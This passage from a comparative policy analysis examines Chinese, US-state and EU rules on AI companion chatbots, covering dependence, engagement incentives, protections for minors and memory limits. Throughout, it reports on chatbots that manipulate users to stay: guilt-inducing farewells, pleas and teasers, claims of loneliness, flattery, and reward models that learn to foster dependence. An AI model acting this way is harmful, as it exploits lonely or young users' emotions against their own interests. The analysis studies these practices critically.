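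The draft would have required a Chinese company to get each user's separate consent before training on their chats, the kind of data Chai used to build its reward model. Singer and Sheehan expected the regulator to soften or drop this requirement because almost all providers train on user conversations. The final text requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information, which in Chinese law includes health information and any personal information about a child under 14. A message about insomnia would probably qualify, but a log entry showing that the user wrote again within ten minutes probably wouldn't, so a company could still use that entry as an engagement label without separate consent. Article 11 regulates the source and quality of training data, but not what the training rewards.

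Users can copy or delete their chat histories, and providers need explicit consent or a legal basis to pass them to anyone else.

### Assessments, filing and penalties

A provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a human-like service, adds related features or makes a major technical change. It must also do so once it has 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, the same thresholds as in the draft. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can inspect companies on site. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filings, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Providers must also register their algorithms under China's existing rules on recommendation systems.

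The assessment covers crisis response, training data, protections for minors and older people, complaints, and how long people use the service. As Just Security notes, emotional dependence isn't a separate category. The draft would have required companies to report on how they carried out Articles 8 to 20, which included the duties to assess dependence and intervene, but the final list dropped that item. A company could still discuss dependence under general safety measures, but the only directly relevant figure it must report is usage time.

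Regulators can issue warnings, order changes and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses to comply or commits a serious violation, they can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and shut down its service. If the violation endangers life or health and causes harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $30,000. Only the threat of a shutdown is likely to matter to a large technology company.

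### What companies did

China's largest AI apps removed their custom characters before any regulator publicly ordered them to. ByteDance's Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Alibaba's Qwen had about 166 million, according to Just Security. Both let people create an assistant with its own name, persona and tone. Doubao told users on July 3 that this feature would close on July 15 because of "product function adjustments", Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* for the South China Morning Post. Qwen said it would disable human-like and user-created agents on July 10 and all remaining agents on July 15. Tencent's Yuanbao had already closed its agents on June 30. By the evening of July 15, the agent tab had disappeared from Doubao, according to 程 (2026) in *告别“赛博恋人”？*.

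The closures also removed tools for tasks such as looking things up, which the Measures don't cover. According to Zhang, users had created too many agents for the platforms to check one by one, so closing the whole feature was safer. A content-safety specialist quoted in 南都N视频's *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务* (2026) thinks the companies had not finished their security assessments. Interviewed by 宋 and 温 (2026) in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, blames compliance costs and the vagueness of "emotional" interaction. These explanations come from outsiders, but they are compatible, because a company that can't tell which of its characters are legal can't easily certify that all of them are.

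ByteDance stayed in the companion business, and Doubao's notice directed users to Maoxiang, the company's separate role-playing app. Just Security cites a Beijing Daily investigation that found only four characters left in Maoxiang's minor mode, all tutors or homework helpers. But the app's July 15 privacy policy said only that it "may" require age verification.

The closures were painful for some users. One woman interviewed by 中国新闻周刊 had used Doubao to imitate the voice and personality of her boyfriend, who had died in a car crash in late June. Four days after she finished, she learned that the feature was closing, and she felt she had lost him again. Another user noticed in April that her "gentle older sister" had become colder and refused hugs, saying she was too young. She suspected the platform was already making changes. The Measures require advance notice of a closure where possible,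 but they don't set a minimum notice period or require a gradual ending.

Enforcement has so far concentrated on sexual content and the protection of minors. In May, before the Measures took effect, the companion app EchoMe left the app stores after a local regulator in Hangzhou pressed it to make changes, and it had not returned by July 21. On July 20 the national regulator announced a four-month campaign on the protection of minors online. 彭 (2026) reports in *AI伴侣乱象调查续* that the campaign's targets included AI apps with sexually suggestive characters, and that a later phase was to check how users enter and leave minor mode. Reporters who returned to another app after July 15 found that it had added identity checks but still offered sexualized characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. Dependence would take much longer to investigate than a character like that, which an inspector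 can spot in a menu.

### Proving an aim

Few companies would write down that they intend to make users dependent. A provider is more likely to set a target such as raising the share of users who return the next day, and to say that people return because the product is good, which may be true. Regulators applying Article 10 therefore have to decide whether a retention target amounts to a goal of inducing dependence.

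Company records could help show a provider's purpose. Suppose a provider tests two farewells and finds that the guilt-inducing one keeps people longer but makes them angry. If it gives that version to everyone, its claim that it was only trying to be useful becomes hard to believe. Reward-model labels and the criteria for launching new versions are similar evidence. The Measures require providers to keep network logs and review their own algorithms, but don't expressly require records of product experiments. The security assessment does cover training data, so a regulator could use it to ask whether any labels were based on users continuing to type.

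A ban on pursuing a particular aim also misses behavior that nobody intended. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings might learn to cultivate its most dependent users even though its developers want to help them. Article 8 may cover this, because it addresses what the service does. But the Chinese verb translated as "induce" can also suggest luring someone on purpose, so a company might argue that intent matters under Article 8 too.

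The ban on aims is most useful to engineers as a restriction on training and product decisions. They can stop rewarding replies for prolonging a conversation and stop choosing new versions by session length. The chatbot may still plead with users to stay because of its base model or a persona prompt, so engineers need a separate rule about what it may say.

### Monitoring and privacy

Providers have to look for over-dependence before they can warn users about it. Zhang says the greatest difficulty in applying the Measures is the lack of measurable thresholds for when an app is inducing addiction and when a user's emotions require human help. The only number in the duties on overuse is two hours, so companies may be tempted to use time as a proxy for dependence, although it is a poor one.

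A detector that looked for better signs of dependence, such as failed attempts to cut down, would have to keep and analyze weeks of conversation. Those stored conversations would amount to a psychological record of someone who may have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else. One Doubao user told 中国新闻周刊 that she could talk to her companion without being on her guard. If she knew that software was scoring her dependence, she might hide those signs or stop seeking comfort that was helping her.

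Providers must also cooperate with government inspections, which makes such records more dangerous in China, where the same Article 8 that bans inducing dependence also bans content that incites subversion or contradicts "socialist core values". The final text is better than the draft on this point. The draft required providers to restrict users who posed major safety risks and report them to the authorities, while the corresponding article now covers risks in the service and has no such reporting duty. Dropping the human takeover also addresses a concern that Singer and Sheehan attribute to the scholar Jeremy Daum, that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse.

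But the softer wording gives providers an incentive not to look for dependent users, because the duty to remind them applies only when the provider "discovers" the problem. Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn users of over-dependence, but it sets no minimum for how many cases they must detect.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, published in a Chinese social science journal, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticize the Measures for loose definitions and for relying on a single criterion to identify vulnerable users. They suggest also considering a user's mental condition. This could help isolated adults whom age-based protections overlook, but providers would have to collect even more sensitive information.

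### The case for the Chinese approach

The best argument for the Measures is that a companion chatbot can harm someone without producing a forbidden sentence. Rules about suicide, sexual content and disclosure don't help a lonely adult whose chatbot is always kind and gradually replaces the other people in their life. Just Security argues that dependence should therefore count as a risk in its own right, at any age, and that regulators should assess it before launch instead of waiting for a family to sue. According to 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, American laws leave adults to manage their own relationships with chatbots except in extreme cases, while China treats users as vulnerable and expects designers to build in social values.

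That argument supports the duty to let people leave more strongly than it supports limits on adults' attachments. Trials have found little average harm from companionship, and the July closures took characters away from contented users as well as dependent ones. Some of those users will move to Maoxiang or to smaller apps with weaker safeguards.

A defender can also say the vague wording is meant to be temporary. Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese regulators often write general duties and leave the definitions and tests to technical standards, which are easier to revise. A standards committee published detailed testing procedures several months after the 2023 rules on generative AI, and the standard for labeling AI-generated content took effect on the same day as the labeling regulation. The committee had invited proposals for a standard on human-like AI by February 2026. But when the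 Measures took effect in July, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of a national standards institute, still described supporting standards as a next step. Companies had to decide which characters to keep before there was an agreed test for dependence.

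## California and other American states: disclosure, minors and a deleted engagement clause

SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, began as a bill that would have required companies to stop their chatbots from encouraging people of any age to use them more. Legislators removed that clause, along with a requirement for independent audits, before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025.

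### How the clause disappeared

The March 28, 2025, version of the bill would have required operators (California's word for providers) to take reasonable steps to keep a chatbot from rewarding users at irregular times or after a varying number of actions. The same steps had to keep it from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the state's pediatricians supported the clause because other digital products had long used variable rewards to raise engagement at the expense of mental health. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed it as an unconstitutional limit on speech.

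Technology trade groups also opposed the bill, but in the passages the committees quoted from their letters, they objected to other provisions: the broad definition of a companion chatbot, the reminders, the cost of audits and users' right to sue.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) analyzed the July 3 version of the bill, which still contained the clause. The clause was gone by September 4. John Bennett's floor analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), lists the main changes in the latest amendments but does not mention the clause, so legislators may have removed it earlier in the summer. None of the three analyses records who asked for the deletion.

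The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support for the bill because of the September amendments. It objected to weaker notices and protections for minors, exemptions for video games and smart speakers, the loss of independent audits, and a delay in reporting until July 2027, but did not cite the missing engagement clause. It warned that the bill would now give parents and users a false sense of protection. Bennett's analysis still describes the bill as a response to emotional manipulation, although no remaining provision restricted such manipulation.

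### What the deleted words would have required of a model

The bill's wording on rewards closely matches psychologists' definitions of variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules, and a regulator could easily have applied it to a mystery outfit or a surprise bonus. Applying it to conversation would have been harder, because the bill didn't define "reward". If a kind word counts as a reward, any chatbot that samples its replies gives rewards irregularly. An engineer could have complied by making the chatbot constantly affectionate, which may attach people to it just as strongly.

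The Assembly committee thought the clause would cover unsolicited messages such as "I miss you", which some apps send to inactive users. A message sent at eight every evening is predictable, so only the clause's wording on engagement would have covered it.

Those words were broad. Under a literal reading, a chatbot would have been encouraging higher response rates if it asked "How was your day?", because any question encourages a response, or if it urged a suicidal user to keep talking until a hotline answered. A court would presumably have read the clause more narrowly, but engineers would have had to guess how narrowly before training the model. They could sensibly have carried out part of the clause with a rule against pressing users to stay after they say goodbye.

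The clause restricted what the chatbot did but not the company's training targets. A company could have kept fitting reward models to conversation length, though it would have struggled to call that a reasonable step toward compliance. It would also have faced lawsuits from users, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation. If a court had counted every manipulative farewell as a violation, there would have been about 49 violations a year for a user who said goodnight to Chai every evening, at the 13.5% rate in the farewell audit.

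### What SB 243 requires

AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the final text of the law, which defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The definition excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, along with limited video game characters and simple voice assistants. Because it depends on what the system can do, it probably covers ChatGPT, as the Assembly committee intended. The committee cited a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT.

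Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it human. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. They may not run a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to an AI and, by default, remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Few people will see the break reminder, judging by how briefly the adults in the trial by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT each day.

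From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and how many crisis referrals they made. Earlier drafts would also have required them to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, the only figure about the chatbot's own conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

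A company can meet nearly all of these duties with notices, filters and a hotline number, and none of them requires it to change how the chatbot responds to a user who wants to end the conversation and go to bed.

### From a veto to Adam's Law

A stricter bill, AB 1064, also passed the legislature in 2025. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it. He argued that the restrictions were so broad they might "lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, and that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely (veto message quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots*, 2026).

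Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. Child safety groups objected to the measure's loopholes and to a company helping to write its own regulations, and the two sponsors halted the effort. Legislators built on the measure's framework in two parallel bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119. Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) notes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

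Another bill, SB 300, would have tightened SB 243's rule on sexual content by replacing "reasonable measures to prevent" with a plain duty to prevent. It passed the Senate 38–0 and reached an Assembly committee in July 2026. SB 1119 has since deleted the passage that SB 300 would have amended, so SB 300 now has little purpose.

SB 1119, called Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 1, 2027, companies that admit children must by default turn off memory and push notifications, and limit chatting to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must either determine users' ages by an approved method or apply the protections to everyone.

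They must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behavior toward children. Several concern engagement and attachment:

- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- claiming to be sentient or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest
- presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
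- using excessive praise or flattery
- encouraging the child to hide their use

The rule on emotional support limits what the chatbot does, so a lonely teenager may still turn to it for comfort as long as it doesn't urge them to. In June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the bill defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The final rule refers instead to praise "disproportionate to the context". Legislators had again removed the word "engagement", but this time they probably made the rule easier to apply. An auditor can judge from a transcript whether praise is disproportionate, but would need the company's records to find out its purpose.

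The requirement for independent audits also returned, with the first due by January 1, 2029, and others every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably excludes most specialist companion apps until then.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. The bill sets no start date for the deletion, so under California's usual practice it takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the new protections do. Companies may well keep the old reminders in the meantime, but the chatbot law doesn't seem to require them to.

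### How the clause returned in other states

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a crisis protocol. Ten also have extra protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and manipulative engagement, such as offering points or rewards. The idea behind California's deleted engagement clause has therefore spread, but mostly as a protection for minors.

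Connecticut uses a different test: a company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The bill Newsom vetoed took a similar approach. This standard is difficult for engineers to meet, because a language model can produce almost anything if a user tries hard enough, and testing cannot rule out every harmful response. Compliance therefore depends on how a court interprets "reasonably foreseeable".

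Colorado's law covers any chatbot that simulates human conversation and requires companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. The state's attorney general released proposed rules on August 11, 2026, which Tobey and colleagues think may shape enforcement. Like China's planned technical standards, such rules can supply details that the law leaves out.

New York went furthest with S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), prohibits twelve categories of "unsafe" feature for users under 18. Five cover suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions, implying a personal relationship with the user, offering personal opinions or emotional appeals, flattery, and unsolicited questions about the user's feelings. Others cover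 sexual content, self-harm and encouraging secrecy. The law applies to almost any conversational generative AI system. A company must check that a user is an adult before offering these features, so adults who haven't passed an age check get the version for minors.

### Comparing the wording

The table compares these laws by applying each to the same few replies. Its judgments are readings of the text, since no court has interpreted any of these provisions.

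| What the chatbot says | Deleted SB 243 clause, all ages | California's SB 1119, children | New York's S9051B, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll be lonely until morning" | Probably prohibited, as encouraging use | Prohibited, as a claim to emotion | Prohibited, as suggesting human emotion |
| "You're leaving already?" | Probably prohibited | Probably prohibited, as discouraging a break | Unclear; perhaps an emotional appeal |
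| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Probably prohibited | Unclear; it delays a break without arguing against it | Probably allowed |
| "How did yesterday's interview go?" | Prohibited if read literally, as encouraging a response | Needs memory, which is off by default | Prohibited, as using personal information from an earlier session |
| "I'm proud of you for telling me that" | Unclear; perhaps a reward | Unclear; perhaps a claim to emotion | Unclear; perhaps flattery or a claim to emotion |

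New York's law probably allows the teaser, the most effective tactic in the farewell experiment. Only one of the law's twelve categories mentions engagement, and it prohibits outputs that both optimize engagement and "supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company that has no guardrail about farewells could argue that there is nothing to supersede. The attorney general can add features that simulate companionship to the list, and might prohibit the teaser that way.

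New York's rule on memory, the most precise of the twelve, bars a chatbot from using information about a user's health, wellbeing or personal life that it acquired more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. Engineers can implement that, but it may have bad results. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts, the law may stop the chatbot from using the allergy information to warn them.

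The same rule could prevent a chatbot from responding to signs of dependence, because those signs appear over weeks. In a letter supporting SB 1119, OpenAI argues that memory helps ChatGPT recognize concerning patterns among teenagers. The company has a commercial interest in memory, but the argument is sound. California's law handles the problem better because its definition of memory excludes information necessary for the child's safety.

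The laws also differ in how they treat mistakes. California requires reasonable measures, so a company with good training and testing has a defense when its chatbot breaks the rules. New York's definition covers features that produce the forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A chatbot that breaks the rule once in a million replies and sends children ten million replies a day would break it ten times a day. If each instance counted as a violation, the company would risk penalties of up to $250,000 a day. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear from the text whether a single unexpected output is enough.

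### The free-speech objection

All of these laws may be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts first ask whether a law depends on the content of speech. If officials must examine a message to decide whether it breaks the law, the state generally has to show that the law serves a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. Otherwise, the law only has to serve a significant public interest and fit that interest reasonably closely.

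The EFF argued that SB 243's engagement clause would be subject to the stricter test and fail it. It said nobody had shown that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting what all users, including adults, could experience. Later trials found small average effects, which somewhat supports this argument, but a state could reply that it wanted to stop manipulation whatever its average effect.

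Litigation over SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive feeds, suggests how courts may treat such rules. The law bars companies from showing minors personalized feeds, or sending them notifications at night and during school hours, without a parent's consent. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued, and the Senate committee noted in April 2025 that courts had blocked the law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court, ruling in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, declined to block the feed rule as a whole, because whether a feed expresses a company's views depends on how its algorithm works. But it blocked a requirement to hide "like" counts from minors by default, which it considered a restriction based on content.

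One defense of chatbot laws is that a chatbot has no right to free speech. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 1119 quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as saying that a toaster has none either. It also cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in a 2024 case that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system's output becomes less connected to any human choice. In a Florida lawsuit over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, a judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defense and let the case proceed. The parties then settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

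Sunstein accepts, though, that restricting an AI's speech may violate people's rights even if chatbots have none. An adult may have a right to hear what a chatbot would say, and a company may have a right to express itself through a character it wrote. Barrett's reasoning might therefore protect deliberate manipulation more than accidental manipulation, because a company would have a stronger claim to protect a line it scripted, such as the instruction that made xAI's Ani "codependent", than a guilt-inducing farewell that its model learned from engagement data.

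The committee also replies that SB 1119 mostly covers "abhorrent" content that an adult could be held liable for saying to a child. That is plausible for sexual messages and encouragement of self-harm, but not for excessive praise or telling a child "I'll miss you", since adults may lawfully do both.

This complicates writing a limit that engineers can use. A rule such as "do not express hurt when the user says goodbye" is easy to train on because it describes the content of the reply, but regulating content also exposes the rule to the stricter constitutional test. Time limits and notification settings are easier to defend because they don't depend on what the chatbot says, but they don't stop it from pleading with the user to stay. A state could instead prohibit companies from using conversation length as a training reward. That rule would probably also be easier to defend than a content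 rule because it singles out no message, but a regulator would need the company's records to enforce it.

### Bans or reasonable measures

Industry groups accept some rules for minors but argue that bans on broad categories of behavior will remove useful products. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) predicts that an earlier draft of New York's law would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, including educational ones. Trade groups made a related point about SB 300, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. They argued that because language models are probabilistic, a plain duty to prevent an output becomes "a de facto strict liability regime", in which a careful company and a careless one are equally liable for the same failure.

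Some evidence supports the first prediction. In China, Doubao and Qwen closed their custom characters, and Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 after families sued it. A company that earns little from teenagers may find it cheaper to exclude them than to train a separate model.

Advocates of bans reply that companies have had years to take reasonable measures and that children are still getting hurt. The Assembly committee cites a letter in which 42 state attorneys general describe parents' reports of chatbots that claimed to be human and to feel abandoned in order to make a child stay longer. Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026) argues that too many of these products are designed to keep children hooked. On strict liability, the committee replies that if companies can't prevent sexual content from reaching minors, there are serious questions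 about whether the products are safe for minors at all.

That reply is convincing for sexual content and encouragement of suicide, where a single failure can do great harm and it is reasonable to expect a company to keep a product from children until failures are extremely rare. It is much less convincing for flattery or a stray "I think", which do little harm once but may do some if repeated every night. A limit on how often these violations occur would make more sense than a ban on every instance.

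Pressuring users to stay is a good candidate for a firm rule. Flourish's clean record in the farewell audit suggests that a company can offer a chatbot that lets people leave, and a child loses nothing of value without the pressure. But neither California nor New York explicitly prohibits it. California comes closest with its rule against discouraging breaks, which protects adults only if the company applies the children's protections to everyone.

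## The European Union: rules on the likely effect of a design

European law on manipulative design is mostly based on effects. A regulator has to show what a design does to people, or is likely to do to them. It doesn't need proof that the company wanted to make its users dependent, or a transcript containing a sentence from a list of forbidden ones.

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç reported that the EU still had no legal framework specific to AI companions. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has since proposed two acts that would change this: the KIDS Act on September 17 and the Digital Fairness Act on November 11. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on each text before it becomes law and may rewrite or drop any provision.

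| Law | Status | Who must comply | What the rule turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Anyone who supplies or deploys an AI system | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm |
| Digital Services Act | In force | Online platforms, with extra duties for the largest | Minors' safety and systemic risks |
| KIDS Act | Proposed | Chatbots open to minors, social media, video platforms, games, app stores | For chatbots, simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependencies |
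| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Businesses that deal with consumers | Practices likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or distort their decisions |

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions, following the Commission's guidelines. All five must hold:

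1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting behavior. They appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and the person decides something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
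5. There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behavior and the harm.

Suppose a companion answers "goodnight" by saying that it will be lonely until morning, and the user stays for twenty minutes. This easily meets the first condition. It probably meets the second too, because the guidelines describe manipulative techniques as those that exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. Under the guidelines, the ban applies even if the provider meant no harm, unless the effect was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. A company whose chatbot learned to plead through training with a reward model therefore couldn't defend itself just by showing that nobody had asked for this behavior.

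The ban covers deceptive techniques and also techniques that people notice but still cannot resist. Labeling every character in an app as fictional would help a provider against a charge of deception, but it would not show that users can resist the app's techniques.

The third condition is harder to meet, because the guidelines require a substantial effect on free choice. Pleas and teasers kept people typing in the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, but many of those people were still insisting that they wanted to leave.

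The fourth condition, significant harm, would defeat most cases. One late night would not meet it, but the guidelines count cumulative effects, duration and the vulnerability of the people affected, so a regulator could consider a year of late nights together. The regulator would then have to show that the chatbot's pleas to stay caused the harm, rather than the loneliness that brought the user to the app. There might be a good case if a teenager lost sleep for months and the logs were full of such pleas. Because kindness is not a manipulative technique, there would be no good case if a user became dependent on a chatbot that was only ever kind.

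According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, the guidelines also list companions "designed to make users more engaged" among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they don't manipulate or deceive. Article 5 therefore doesn't ban engagement-maximizing design in itself. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

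Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it has the same conditions on distorted behavior and significant harm as Article 5(1)(a). The guidelines' examples include a toy that keeps children playing by encouraging increasingly risky challenges and a therapy chatbot that gets people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. A teenager would be covered because of age, and a housebound widow perhaps because of age or disability. A healthy forty-year-old man whose wife has just left him would not be covered, however lonely he is, and would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

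Under the guidelines, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot should take "effective and verifiable measures" against manipulation before release, such as safe design and technical safeguards, but the guidelines don't specify which replies those measures should prevent. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) concludes that Article 5 is of limited use against companions, partly because it is so unclear which practices count as manipulative. Outside Article 5, many chatbots fall into the AI Act's "limited risk" category, which, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*, requires only that users be told they are talking to a machine.

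### The Digital Services Act and TikTok

The Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating addictive design. Its Article 28 requires online platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, but exempts platforms run by micro or small companies. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on this duty in July 2025. They include a suggestion to turn off by default any features that can contribute to excessive use. The largest services, such as Instagram and TikTok, must also assess and reduce systemic risks to minors.

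In early 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, and the case was still at this stage when Galissaire described it in late September. If the Commission confirms the finding, it will establish that a combination of ordinary features can be unlawful because of the risk it creates.

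That precedent might not apply to a companion app. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and disseminates it to the public, and a private chat with a character is not disseminated to the public. A chatbot inside Snapchat is part of a service the act already covers, and an app with a public gallery of user-made characters may be a platform with respect to the gallery. A standalone app with only private conversations probably falls outside the definition.

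### What the KIDS Act would require of chatbots

The KIDS Act is mainly about social media. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, children under 15 could not open accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms, but those aged 13 and 14 could have a restricted account that a parent sets up and supervises.

Chatbots have no equivalent age limit. In *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, members of the European Parliament had proposed a minimum age of 16 for AI companions as well as social media, unless parents agree. Two days before the Commission presented its proposal, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that a draft would restrict chatbots for under-15s. The Commission chose instead to regulate how chatbots behave toward children.

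The proposal covers both "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the distinction has little legal significance because both have the same duties. Treating them alike largely avoids the problem, found in China's Measures, of deciding when an assistant has become a companion. It also fits how children use these products. In a YouGov survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17, reported by Galissaire (2026) in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it.

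Under Article 14, the provider of a chatbot open to minors would have to:

- avoid features and behaviors that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- by default, not reuse information from a minor's earlier interactions, except where safety requires it
- assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards

A chatbot built into a social network, video platform or game would not be allowed to start automatically or appear prominently. The service could not encourage minors to use the chatbot and would have to make opting out easy.

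Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026). The provision is narrower than her statement, since it restricts a simulated friendship only if the friendship is likely to create dependence.

Micro and small companies would not have to monitor risks after release. EU law generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. A company that small can run a companion app used by a large number of children, and monitoring after release is the duty most likely to detect dependence.

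The protections would apply to every user unless the provider has established that the person is over 18. As in New York, an adult who doesn't want to prove their age would get the children's version. The widow might have to pass an age check before her companion could remember her.

The proposal's rules on addictive design leave a gap for chatbots. Article 9 prohibits designs "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, such as endless feeds, autoplay, notifications that pull children back, and features that take away benefits if they don't return regularly. But it applies to social media and video platforms. If a companion app took away a child's streak after one missed day, Article 14 would have to cover it instead, and a streak doesn't obviously simulate a relationship.

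### The memory problem

A companion that remembers a child's favorite song and yesterday's argument seems to know the child. The proposal restricts memory on the grounds that it lets chatbots accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. But if a child tells a chatbot one evening that they want to die and asks for help with fractions the next, a chatbot with no memory of the first conversation will explain the fractions without asking how the child is. The safety exception in Article 14 is meant for such cases.

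The exception is difficult to build because software has to decide what is necessary for safety before anyone knows what the child will say next. A provider could store everything and tell the model to use it only in an emergency. But the model would then have the child's whole history in its context for every reply, and an inspector could not easily tell whether that history had affected the reply's tone.

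It would be better to have a separate program read each conversation when it ends and save a short note only if it finds a danger such as self-harm or abuse. The next evening, the chatbot would have a note that the child had mentioned suicide and that it should check on them, but no record of the song or the argument. An inspector could read a sample of these notes. The program would still miss some dangers, and it might save notes about harmless remarks such as "I'm dying of boredom."

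A note that the chatbot is justified in keeping can also deepen attachment. The chatbot could use the same remembered fact to say "I've been worrying about you all night" or to ask "Have you been able to tell anyone about this?" The limit on memory therefore needs a matching constraint on how the chatbot uses what it is allowed to remember.

Dependence is harder for the exception to handle because its signs are spread over weeks. If preventing dependence counts as safety, almost anything a child says about friends, sleep or evening plans becomes relevant, and the exception leaves little of the rule in force. If it doesn't count, a chatbot can't detect that a child has tried to stop using it four times.

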